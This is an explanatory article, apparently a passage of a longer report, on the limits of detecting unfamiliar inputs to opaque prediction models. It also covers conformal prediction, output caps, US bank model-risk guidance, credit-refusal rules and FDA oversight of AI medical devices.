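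A buyer also cannot simply pick the winner of a published benchmark. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors for image models on 17 datasets and found that their rankings reversed repeatedly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every detector also accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar ones on at least one dataset. Some of the detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best label, and others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. On bird photographs, a detector of the first type accepted 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second type accepted 23%, but the second type did better on a large general collection. Rejecting an image if either signal, or the original detector's score, was unusually low reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that one detector accepted from 42.6%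 to 30.5%.

A badly built test can also make a good detector look useless. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a detector scored 0.326 on a class that was meant to be unfamiliar but was in the training data. After the researchers removed that class from the training data, the score rose to 0.911.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach of using a predictive model's uncertainty or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. A model can be uncertain about a borderline borrower even if the bank has thousands of similar borrowers. They argue that larger models, more data and better uncertainty estimates do not remove the mismatch between what these methods measure and whether an input is unfamiliar. A bank may want to refer borderline applicants too, but it then needs to know whether an alarm indicates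 a borderline applicant or an unfamiliar one.

### Why no detector works everywhere

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that out-of-distribution detection can't be learned in general. By "learnable" they mean that, as the training data grow, a method's error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs look like. This is impossible if the same input can belong to either group, and it can be impossible even if the groups never overlap. For detectors based on ordinary neural networks, for example, detection is then learnable only if there are finitely many possible inputs.

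Detection is difficult because the detector learns only from familiar cases. Suppose no past borrower has a debt ratio between 45 and 46. The gap may be due to chance, or a new type of applicant may be about to fill it. The training data are identical in both situations, so the detector must treat an applicant in the gap the same way in both, and will be wrong in one. An extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for AUC.

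The theorems rule out a universal detector but still allow useful ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the impossibility result but also shows that detection is learnable if unfamiliar cases always lie more than a known distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept every case within that distance of a training case and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. This fits the intensive-care results, where patients from another database were easy to detect but younger patients from the same database were not.

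### Disagreement among models

A bank can also refer applicants when several models disagree about them, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend for medical images. If the models predict numbers, the bank could refer any applicant for whom the predictions differ by more than, say, 20 percentage points. Models A and B from the debt-ratio example differ by more than that at a ratio of 70.

The check misses any fault the models share, such as the asthma pattern. Models can also agree because they extrapolate in the same way. For example, ten tree ensembles may give nearly the same prediction for a debt ratio of 100 without any evidence for it.

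### Choosing a threshold for referral

Suppose a bank's model scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 200 are unfamiliar, and makes dangerous errors on 100 of those 200. A detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for familiar applicants and 1.28 for unfamiliar ones. This gives an AUROC of about 0.82, close to the best result of Wu and colleagues. If the detector is as likely to flag the 100 errors as the other unfamiliar cases, the bank has these choices.

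| Threshold | Familiar applicants referred | Total referred | Dangerous errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 130 | 85 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 560 | 64 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 1,080 | 50 |
| 0.52 | 30% | 3,100 | 22 |
| −0.36 | 64% | 6,490 | 5 |

The first 130 referrals catch 15 errors, or about one for every nine referrals. Moving from the fourth row to the last adds 3,390 referrals and catches 17 more errors, or about one for every 200. The right threshold depends on the cost of a review, the cost of an error, and how many staff the bank has. The bank can't calculate the last column in advance, because it doesn't know how many unfamiliar applicants will apply or how often the model will be wrong about them.

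Estimating a model's accuracy on new cases before the outcomes are known is unreliable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 1,444 trained models and found that they worked for some kinds of change in the data, such as artificial image corruption, but not across complex real-world changes. The *Science of Safe AI* workshop named the lack of known correct answers as the main limit on monitoring a system while it runs.

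*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that a network's confidence was better at detecting misclassified images than scores based on its internal features, although those scores were better at detecting unfamiliar images. A hospital that selects images for human review only because they look unfamiliar may therefore review many that the network classified correctly and miss errors on ordinary images.

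In the table, an error counts as caught once it reaches a person, but the person still has to correct it. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they receive, the bank that refers 1,080 applicants lets through 75 errors instead of 50. A reviewer who sees only the score has no basis for correcting it. About 95% of the 1,080 referrals contain no dangerous error, so a reviewer who approves every score will nearly always be right and has little reason to look harder.

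Referral is more useful if the reviewer has the full record and knows why the software stopped the case. A loan officer who reads "Debt and card use are both high, and no past borrower had this combination" knows what to check. If reviewers also record their own estimate before they see the model's, the bank can measure whether they ever change a decision.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from past errors. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. It takes 99 patients whom it kept out of training, calculates the size of the model's error for each and sorts the errors. If the 95th smallest is 4 days, it reports each new prediction as a range of plus or minus 4 days. If the new patient comes from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is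 therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95%, and the range contains the true stay. With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the hospital uses the error at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee holds for any model, however opaque. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method returns a set of plausible answers, and a bank can refer any applicant whose set contains both "repays" and "defaults" for human review.

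But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the ranges could miss every patient in a group that makes up 5% of admissions and still meet it. Referral also concentrates the errors in the cases that are decided automatically. Suppose 1,000 applications to a bank produce 50 wrong sets and 400 sets that contain both answers. Those 400 are referred and can't be wrong, so all 50 errors are among the 600 applications that the bank decides automatically, an error rate of 8.3%.

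The guarantee lapses when the data source changes, because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large at another hospital, a 95% range contains the true value only 67% of the time. The engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues showed similar drops. The new hospital can restore the guarantee by recalculating the threshold from its own patients, but it has to wait for their outcomes, which takes days if the model predicts length of stay. A lender has to wait years to learn the outcomes of its loans.

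### Output caps and fallback models

An output cap replaces any prediction outside set limits with the nearest limit. It doesn't depend on anyone or anything detecting that an input is strange. But it helps only if it changes the decision. Suppose a bank approves every applicant with a predicted risk below 10% and sets a minimum prediction of 2%. Model B's prediction of 1.8% for an applicant with a debt ratio of 100 becomes 2%, and the bank still approves the loan.

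A cap relative to a reference model can be more effective. If f is the opaque model's prediction, f₀ the reference model's and δ the largest permitted gap, the bank uses

min(max(f, f₀ − δ), f₀ + δ)

If the reference tree predicts 30% for this applicant and δ is 15 points, the capped prediction is 15%, and the bank refuses the loan. With the cap, the output can never differ from the reference by more than 15 points, and no search or proof is needed to establish that limit. However, the cap also reduces large deviations when the opaque model is right, and it does not correct a fault that both models share.

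A fallback replaces the opaque model when a check fails. If an applicant's income is missing, for instance, the bank can use an additive model trained without income. People can calculate that model's limits by hand, though it may be extrapolating too. If no model is suitable, the system needs a safe default that fits the decision. A hospital can admit the patient, which takes up a bed. A bank can refuse the loan, which is unfair to a good applicant, or offer a small one. Limiting loans to $1,000 each for 200 unfamiliar applicants keeps the total loss of principal to at most $200,000 however wrong the scores are, and the repayments provide data from outside the tested region.

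### Language models

Language models take text as input, and text has no natural order or range. Doctors' notes can't be ranked from low to high as debt ratios can, so a monotonicity constraint can't be applied to them. Shape functions also fail, because a word like "asthma" has no fixed contribution to risk when "asthma" and "no history of asthma" mean opposite things.

Developers can recover some of this structure by using a language model to extract age, symptoms and test results from a note and feed them to an additive or monotone model, just as a network can measure a shadow on an X-ray for an additive model. The language model may extract them wrongly, however. Developers can also test whether adding a serious symptom to a note ever makes a language model's advice less urgent, but they can't test every way of phrasing the symptom.

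Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder with language models. A hospital that buys one rarely has the model's training data, so it can only measure how far a new note is from the notes it tested the model on. That distance can also mislead, because adding "not" to a sentence may reverse its meaning but barely change the distance.

Deployments therefore rely more on limits imposed from outside the model. The *Science of Safe AI* report notes that designers of systems that interact with people, including language models, currently emphasise safe defaults and fail-safe modes, and that making such systems fail gracefully is still an open problem. A numerical cap can't limit free text, but a hospital can restrict the model to a fixed list of answers, such as "see a doctor today" and "book a routine appointment", and send everything else to a nurse. It can also prevent the model from prescribing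 drugs or discharging patients by itself. These measures restrict what the model can do even if nobody understands why it gives a particular answer, but they don't stop it from choosing the wrong answer from the list.

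## How banks and their supervisors handle the risk

Banks decide which tests, constraints and run-time limits a model needs, and supervisors examine how they decide. In the United States, banks and supervisors have used federal guidance on model risk since 2011. Model risk is the harm that can result from basing decisions on the output of a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a much shorter text. The Federal Reserve announced the new text as SR 26-2 in its letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*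 (2026), and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

### Four checks and what each can find outside the data

Both texts describe three parts of validation (conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring) and a general principle called effective challenge. Model B from the debt-ratio example illustrates what a bank could find with each. It fits all the bank's records, which end at a debt ratio of 60, but above 60 its predicted risk falls as debt rises.

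Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, data and assumptions, which can expose the fault before the bank makes any loans. In 2011 the agencies recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a reviewer varies the inputs and checks whether the output changes as expected. Like the altered test cases described earlier, this analysis reveals model B's fault only if the reviewer tries ratios above 60.

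The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested changing several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions. This could find the hidden unit that lowers the predicted risk of applicants with both high debt and high card use. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extreme values, so trying them all on one applicant takes only 760 runs of the model.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what later happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The agencies warned in 2011 that a held-out sample is no substitute for back-testing, and a later period can contain conditions that a random sample of old records lacks. But outcomes analysis can't reveal model B's fault until the bank has lent to people with ratios above 60. If the bank approves 500 such loans a month and waits two years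 for each loan's final result, it will have made 12,000 of them before the first results are complete, though missed payments would give an earlier warning.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Under the 2011 text, if a model works well only for a certain range of input values, the bank should watch for cases near or outside that range, as a range check does. The bank should also study overrides, where staff overrule the model. If loan officers keep refusing heavily indebted applicants whom model B rates as safe, their decisions are evidence of a fault in the model even before anyone defaults.

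The agencies also recommended benchmarking, which means comparing the model with another one, but warned that a bank should not take too much comfort from a good match. This warning applies to the pneumonia models, because the logistic regression and the neural networks had probably learned the same misleading pattern about asthma.

Effective challenge means that informed, objective people criticise the model and have enough authority to get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales team that earns commission on every loan has little reason to report that model B approves too many people, so the bank needs critics from outside that team.

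### Extreme inputs in the 2011 and 2026 texts

The 2011 guidance addresses untested inputs in its discussion of model testing: "Extreme values for inputs should be evaluated to identify any boundaries of model effectiveness." For validation, it also recommends stress tests over a wide range of inputs to find the conditions in which a model becomes unstable or inaccurate.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, lists testing on cases outside the development sample and on later periods, comparing alternative assumptions, and assessing the data. It does not mention extreme inputs. It includes "outlier analysis" as part of outcomes analysis, where the bank already knows what happened.

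| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme input values | Banks should test them | No mention |
| Changing several inputs at once | Suggested as a way to find interactions | No mention |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Independence of reviewers | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisation |
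| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

A bank that already tests extreme inputs can continue despite the omission, and the general advice to understand a model's limitations gives it a reason to. But a developer who follows only the examples in the 2026 text could test model B on past borrowers, later borrowers and alternative assumptions without ever trying a debt ratio of 70. The text also says that for some models interpretability measures may be more practical than a review of the theory behind them. This suits an opaque model, which often has no theory to review.

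According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also dropped the detailed passages on overrides, benchmarking procedures and code checks, and on reporting lines and pay for the people who validate models. The three parts of validation remain, but banks have more freedom in how they carry them out.

### How far the 2026 guidance reaches

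The 2026 text sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has never tested its model above a ratio of 60 therefore cannot criticise the bank under the guidance for that gap alone. The examiner would have to show that the gap contributed to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

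According to the Federal Reserve text, the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models or activities unusual for a community bank. An opaque lending model could make the guidance relevant to a small bank, but a small bank that buys such a model from a vendor may have few people able to test it. Even if the vendor withholds its code, data or method, the guidance recommends that the bank learn how the model works in general and compare its predictions with outcomes.

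The agencies exclude generative models, which produce text or other content, and agentic models, which act on their own, from the guidance because they consider them new and fast-changing. The guidance does cover other AI models, such as a neural network or tree ensemble that predicts default. If a bank uses a language model to extract an applicant's income from pay slips and then feeds the figure to a monotone credit model, the guidance covers only the credit model. For the language model, the agencies refer banks to their ordinary risk management.

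The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A cap on the output or a range check on the inputs would probably be excluded. A short scorecard is harder to classify, because statistical methods determine its points but the new definition covers only "complex" methods.

The OCC used the same bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to withdraw its 1997 guidance for examiners of credit scoring models and to announce that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it as of mid-November 2026. The FDIC did issue a different request, which concerns examinations of banks' information technology,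 according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

### Supporters, critics and the supervision of AI

Supporters of the change argue that examiners had treated the old guidance as rules. Orrick reports industry complaints that supervisors applied it more strictly than intended, especially to community banks. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it allows for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

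The article accepts that the old framework did not suit language models but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. The article infers that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI, regardless of the new text. They may well ask, but the 2026 text rules out criticism for non-compliance, so a bank with a weak answer has less to fear than before.

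In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because she feared they would hinder oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Harker (2026) is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

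The OCC has since given its examiners more detailed advice in *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November. The document introduces a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence", and creates no new duties for banks. A bank may classify a use of AI by its consequences, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight instead of its technical sophistication, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

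The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's example of a four-tier scale puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. But the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance still governs other models. An ordinary neural network that approves loans can therefore be critical because of its consequences, while the April guidance, the main text on how to validate it, leaves out extreme inputs.

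Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes after approval. The same concern can apply to an ordinary credit model if its vendor updates it. As the kidney networks showed, even changing the random seed can alter a model's behaviour on unusual inputs while its test score stays the same.

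In June 2026, CNA reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other risky areas and to say whether they had "kill switches". By October, the questions were mostly about autonomous agents and cyberattacks, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for AI.

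### Rules in the UK and the European Union

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a firmer line on independence than the US agencies, which now say that the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers work in the organisation. The UK regulator's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, makes independent validation one of its five principles. The other four cover identifying and classifying models, governance, model development and use, and measures to reduce model risk. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

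The European Central Bank's guide to internal models also covers models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Its 2025 revision added a section on machine learning. Under that section, a bank should be able to explain a machine-learning model and show that better performance justifies its complexity. This resembles the milder version of Rudin's proposal, because the bank must compare the model with a simpler one to show that the complexity improves performance.

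The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Once the Act's postponed duties apply, providers will have to make these systems appropriately accurate and robust, state their accuracy in the instructions for use, and make them resilient to errors and inconsistencies. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve that resilience, and a fallback model for incomplete applications would be one example. The Act sets no numerical limit on how wrong a prediction can be, and a stated accuracy is normally an average from a test, so model B could still have an excellent figure.

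### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a more direct effect on which models lenders can use. Under the Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

With an additive model, the lender can calculate the reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on the regulation describes a method that compares the applicant, feature by feature, with people who only just passed. For example, if the bank refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default (a logit of about −2.2), it would refuse an applicant whose chance is 47.5% (a logit of −0.1) under its three-feature additive model.

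| Feature | Applicant's contribution | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| Debt ratio | +1.2 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Years in current job | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The three differences add up to exactly 2.1, the gap between this applicant's score and the threshold. The bank can truthfully name missed payments first and the debt ratio second.

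An opaque model has no separate contributions to compare, so a lender has to estimate them with a method such as SHAP, and the estimate can be wrong. In the earlier example, SHAP gave card use a share of +2.25 for an applicant to whom the hidden unit did not apply. If the bank refused this applicant, it could list card use as a main reason in its letter, although using the card less would not have changed that part of the score.

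Monotonicity makes a bank's stated reasons for refusing a loan more trustworthy. Suppose model B gives an applicant with a debt ratio of 65 a 37.8% chance of default, and the bank refuses the loan for too much debt. If the applicant then borrowed elsewhere and raised the ratio to 85, the prediction would fall to 7.6% and the bank would approve the application. In a monotone model, more debt can never improve the score, so borrowing more could not reverse a refusal for too much debt.

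In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for refusing credit. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it applies regardless of the circular. The OCC also assumes this duty in its November framework. The Legal 500 reports that the OCC rates risk partly by whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a refusal notice, and that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

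But the duty applies only to refusals, and model B's most expensive errors are approvals, such as a loan to someone with a debt ratio of 100 and a predicted risk of 1.8%. The bank could calculate reasons for approvals too, particularly for unusual applicants. If "high debt ratio" were listed as a main reason for approval, a loan officer would see that something was wrong.

### Scorecards and monotone models in lending

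These pressures favour models whose behaviour a bank can explain. Scorecards are the traditional choice, because staff can read the reasons for a refusal from the points. Tan writes that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which heavier use of credit lowers the estimated risk, however well it fits the data. He describes boosted trees with monotonicity constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling, but he gives no survey of lenders, so the share that use such models is unclear.

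Some lenders and vendors use monotone neural networks. FICO's *Trusted AI*, an article by the company behind the best-known US credit score, describes networks in which the user chooses whether the score should rise or fall as each input increases, and the training program restricts the signs of the weights to match. For example, the score should improve when a customer pays off a larger share of the balance. FICO says that its method guarantees the best-fitting model, but the article includes no comparison, and training by gradient descent does not normally guarantee this.

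Tan goes further and claims that SR 11-7 turned monotonicity into a governance requirement. The 2011 passages on model development and conceptual soundness don't mention monotonicity, and neither does the 2026 text. Under both, a model should make sense and the bank should be able to show that it does. A monotonicity constraint is a convenient way to show this, but it is more an industry practice than an explicit federal rule.

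### Block-additive models at the Bank of England

Central banks have a similar need to explain their forecasts, and their researchers have tried models that are neither fully additive nor fully opaque. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper, review what they call blockwise additive models. The developer sorts the features into blocks, and the model adds up one score per block:

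F(x) = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + … + fₚ(block p)

Features can interact within a block but not across blocks.

The paper's main example is a model of UK inflation that the two researchers built with a colleague. Its five blocks cover the long-run trend, global demand, domestic demand, global supply and domestic supply. Each block uses up to 200 boosted trees. Monotonicity constraints separate demand from supply by requiring lower unemployment to go with higher inflation in the demand block and lower inflation in the supply block. On data not used for training, the model forecast inflation about as well as a random forest and ordinary boosted trees, but the paper gives no error figures to show how close the results were.

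Unemployment appears in two blocks with opposite directions, so the forecast as a whole is not monotone in unemployment. The constraints let a lender explain a forecast by dividing it between demand and supply, but they don't guarantee which way the total will move when unemployment changes. To guarantee the direction, a lender would have to constrain a feature the same way in every block where it appears.

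The block structure would also make a lender's worst case much easier to find. Suppose a credit model has 20 features in five separate blocks of four, and its trees divide each feature into at most ten bands. A program can check the up to 10,000 combinations in each block, or 50,000 in total, and add up the blocks' highest scores. Without blocks, there would be up to 10²⁰ combinations. The blocks also reduce the number of feature pairs that can interact from 190 to 30. If debt ratio and card use were in different blocks, the model could not contain the hidden unit that depends on both.

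Such limits are easier to impose in inflation forecasting than in lending. Inflation records are short and their indicators move together, so Buckmann and Potjagailo expect constraints to keep a model from learning accidental patterns. A lender with data on a million loans has less need of constraints for this purpose. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite a 2024 study by Chen and Ye in which a model of this type matched unconstrained neural networks on three financial datasets, but in that study a program chose the blocks from the data.

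Another example comes closer to a test outside the training data. The economist Goulet Coulombe built a neural network for US inflation with separate blocks for expectations, economic activity and energy prices. It did about as well as the alternatives before 2020 and better than all of them afterwards, when inflation rose sharply. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single episode.

### When the economy leaves the data

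Banks have lost the most money from model failures when conditions changed for many borrowers at once. The American Banker article traces SR 11-7 to banks' reliance, before the 2008 financial crisis, on risk and valuation models that underestimated how strongly losses would be correlated under extreme stress.

Suppose a bond contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and investors lose money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 27,000. Now suppose the chance of default is 3% in nine years out of ten, and 23% in the tenth because house prices fall everywhere. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is almost one in ten. A bank that checked only whether the average prediction was right could miss the difference, and records that covered only good years would contain no sign of it.

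Tan tested a milder version of the problem by training credit models on mortgages from the boom and testing them on mortgages from the crisis. The default rates in the two periods differed by a factor of seven. If 1% of borrowers defaulted in the boom and 7% in the crisis, a model could still rank the borrowers correctly while underestimating their average risk sevenfold. AUC would not show this error because it measures only the ranking.

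Some of his models included a neural network that condensed each borrower's payment history into a few risk measures. During the crisis, these measures improved or worsened the ranking depending on the random seed. This is another case in which the training data did not determine how a model would behave on different data.

Tan then added two public economic indicators. When he supplied them as ordinary input features, the crisis predictions got worse. When he used them to adjust how the network weighed past events, AUC rose by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, though he had chosen three of the five seeds for this result afterwards. In a repeat on loans from a second company, Freddie Mac, with the plan fixed in advance, AUC rose by 0.006 to 0.013 for all five seeds. Under ordinary conditions, supplying the indicators as input features worked better than using them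 to adjust the weighting. A bank that compared the two designs on held-out data from the boom would therefore have picked the one that did worse in the crisis.

On Fannie Mae loans from 2020 and 2021, the gain was only a quarter to a third as large as in the crisis. Lenders also let many borrowers suspend their payments during the pandemic, so a loan without a default no longer showed that the borrower could have paid without help. Payment relief affected these records much as intensive care had affected those of the pneumonia patients with asthma. A model trained on them could underestimate the risk of the same borrowers once the relief ends.

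## How hospitals and device regulators handle the risk

Bank supervisors examine how a bank manages all its models, whereas medical regulators usually assess one product at a time. They start from the product's intended use, which states what it detects or treats, in which patients, who operates it, and with what equipment. The maker tests the product on such patients, and the regulator authorises it for that use. The intended use is in effect a written description of the tested region. In the United States, it restricts the maker's advertising more than it restricts doctors, who may generally use an authorised device on other patients.

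### An eye test that refuses poor photographs

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its intended use is limited to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it requires one particular model of camera. It excludes pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people who have had laser treatment or injections in the eye.

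The software first checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator takes them again, with drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If they still fail, the device gives no result. Otherwise it recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. A reading centre in Wisconsin graded more extensive images of the same eyes. Of the 852 patients with complete grades, the device gave no result for 33 and the following results for the other 819.

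| Device's answer | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Repeat in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The system detected the disease in 87.4% of the patients who had it and correctly gave a negative result for 89.5% of those who did not. The trial's main figures, adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the minimums the researchers had set in advance.

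A quality check catches blurred or dark photographs, but it would pass a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar eye disease. The share of refusals also depends on the clinic. When Google tried a similar system in Thailand, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months, partly because of poor lighting (Beede et al., 2020). Nurses then had to refer people whose eyes might have been healthy. Refusing 4% of patients, as IDx-DR did in its trial, causes little disruption, but a clinic that has to refer one patient in five may stop using the device.

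### Routes to the US market

The FDA reviews devices that contain AI through three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route, which IDx-DR took, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

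Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230, and none used a large language model or other generative AI. MedTech Dive notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

So most of these devices reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, usually without a new clinical trial. This is reasonable when the two devices fail on the same inputs. But two networks can be equally accurate on a set of stored images and differ in accuracy on images from another scanner, as the eye-disease networks with different random seeds did.

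Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Almost half didn't state the design of the study behind the device, and only six reported data from a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries show. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency leaves out most of the information in the applications. Hospitals often can't find out from the public record whether a device's test patients resembled their own.

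Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) counted recalls among 950 devices authorised by late 2024. Sixty devices, or about 6%, had a combined 182 recalls, most often because of wrong measurements or diagnoses. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial supporting them. A recall can be as minor as a software fix, so the count doesn't measure harm. It also excludes faults nobody has noticed, such as a network's failure to detect one kind of tumour.

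In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI device software. It would fill some of these gaps by recommending that companies describe the model and its data, report results for patient subgroups as well as the average, and explain how they will monitor the device's performance once it is in use.

### Changes after authorisation

A device maker normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits machine learning poorly, because makers want to retrain their models as new data arrive. Since 2022 US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out how each will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new authorisation.

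Suppose the maker of an eye test plans to add a second camera. The plan could require the retrained network to detect the disease in at least 85% of 200 new patients who have it. If the network misses that target, the old version stays in use.

Such a plan catches only what its test can measure. If the old version found 180 of the 200 cases and the new one misses ten more, all in patients with an unusual kind of bleeding, the new version finds 170 and passes at exactly 85%. The FDA could have required a separate minimum for that group, but only if someone had thought of the group beforehand.

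### Software that escapes review

Some medical software isn't legally a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in its guidance on clinical decision support. Under the first, software that analyses medical images or signals doesn't qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must also work with medical information about patients or general medical knowledge, and support a health professional's decision. Fourth, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Alerts about drug interactions are a typical example of exempt software, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers.

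The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had denied the exemption to software that offered only one recommendation. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* links that rule to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

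Critics had objected that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software added conditions that weren't in the statute, according to the Covington law firm's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA didn't ask for public comments on the revised text, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that on the day the agency released the revision, it also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software and relaxed its policy on certain prediction software.

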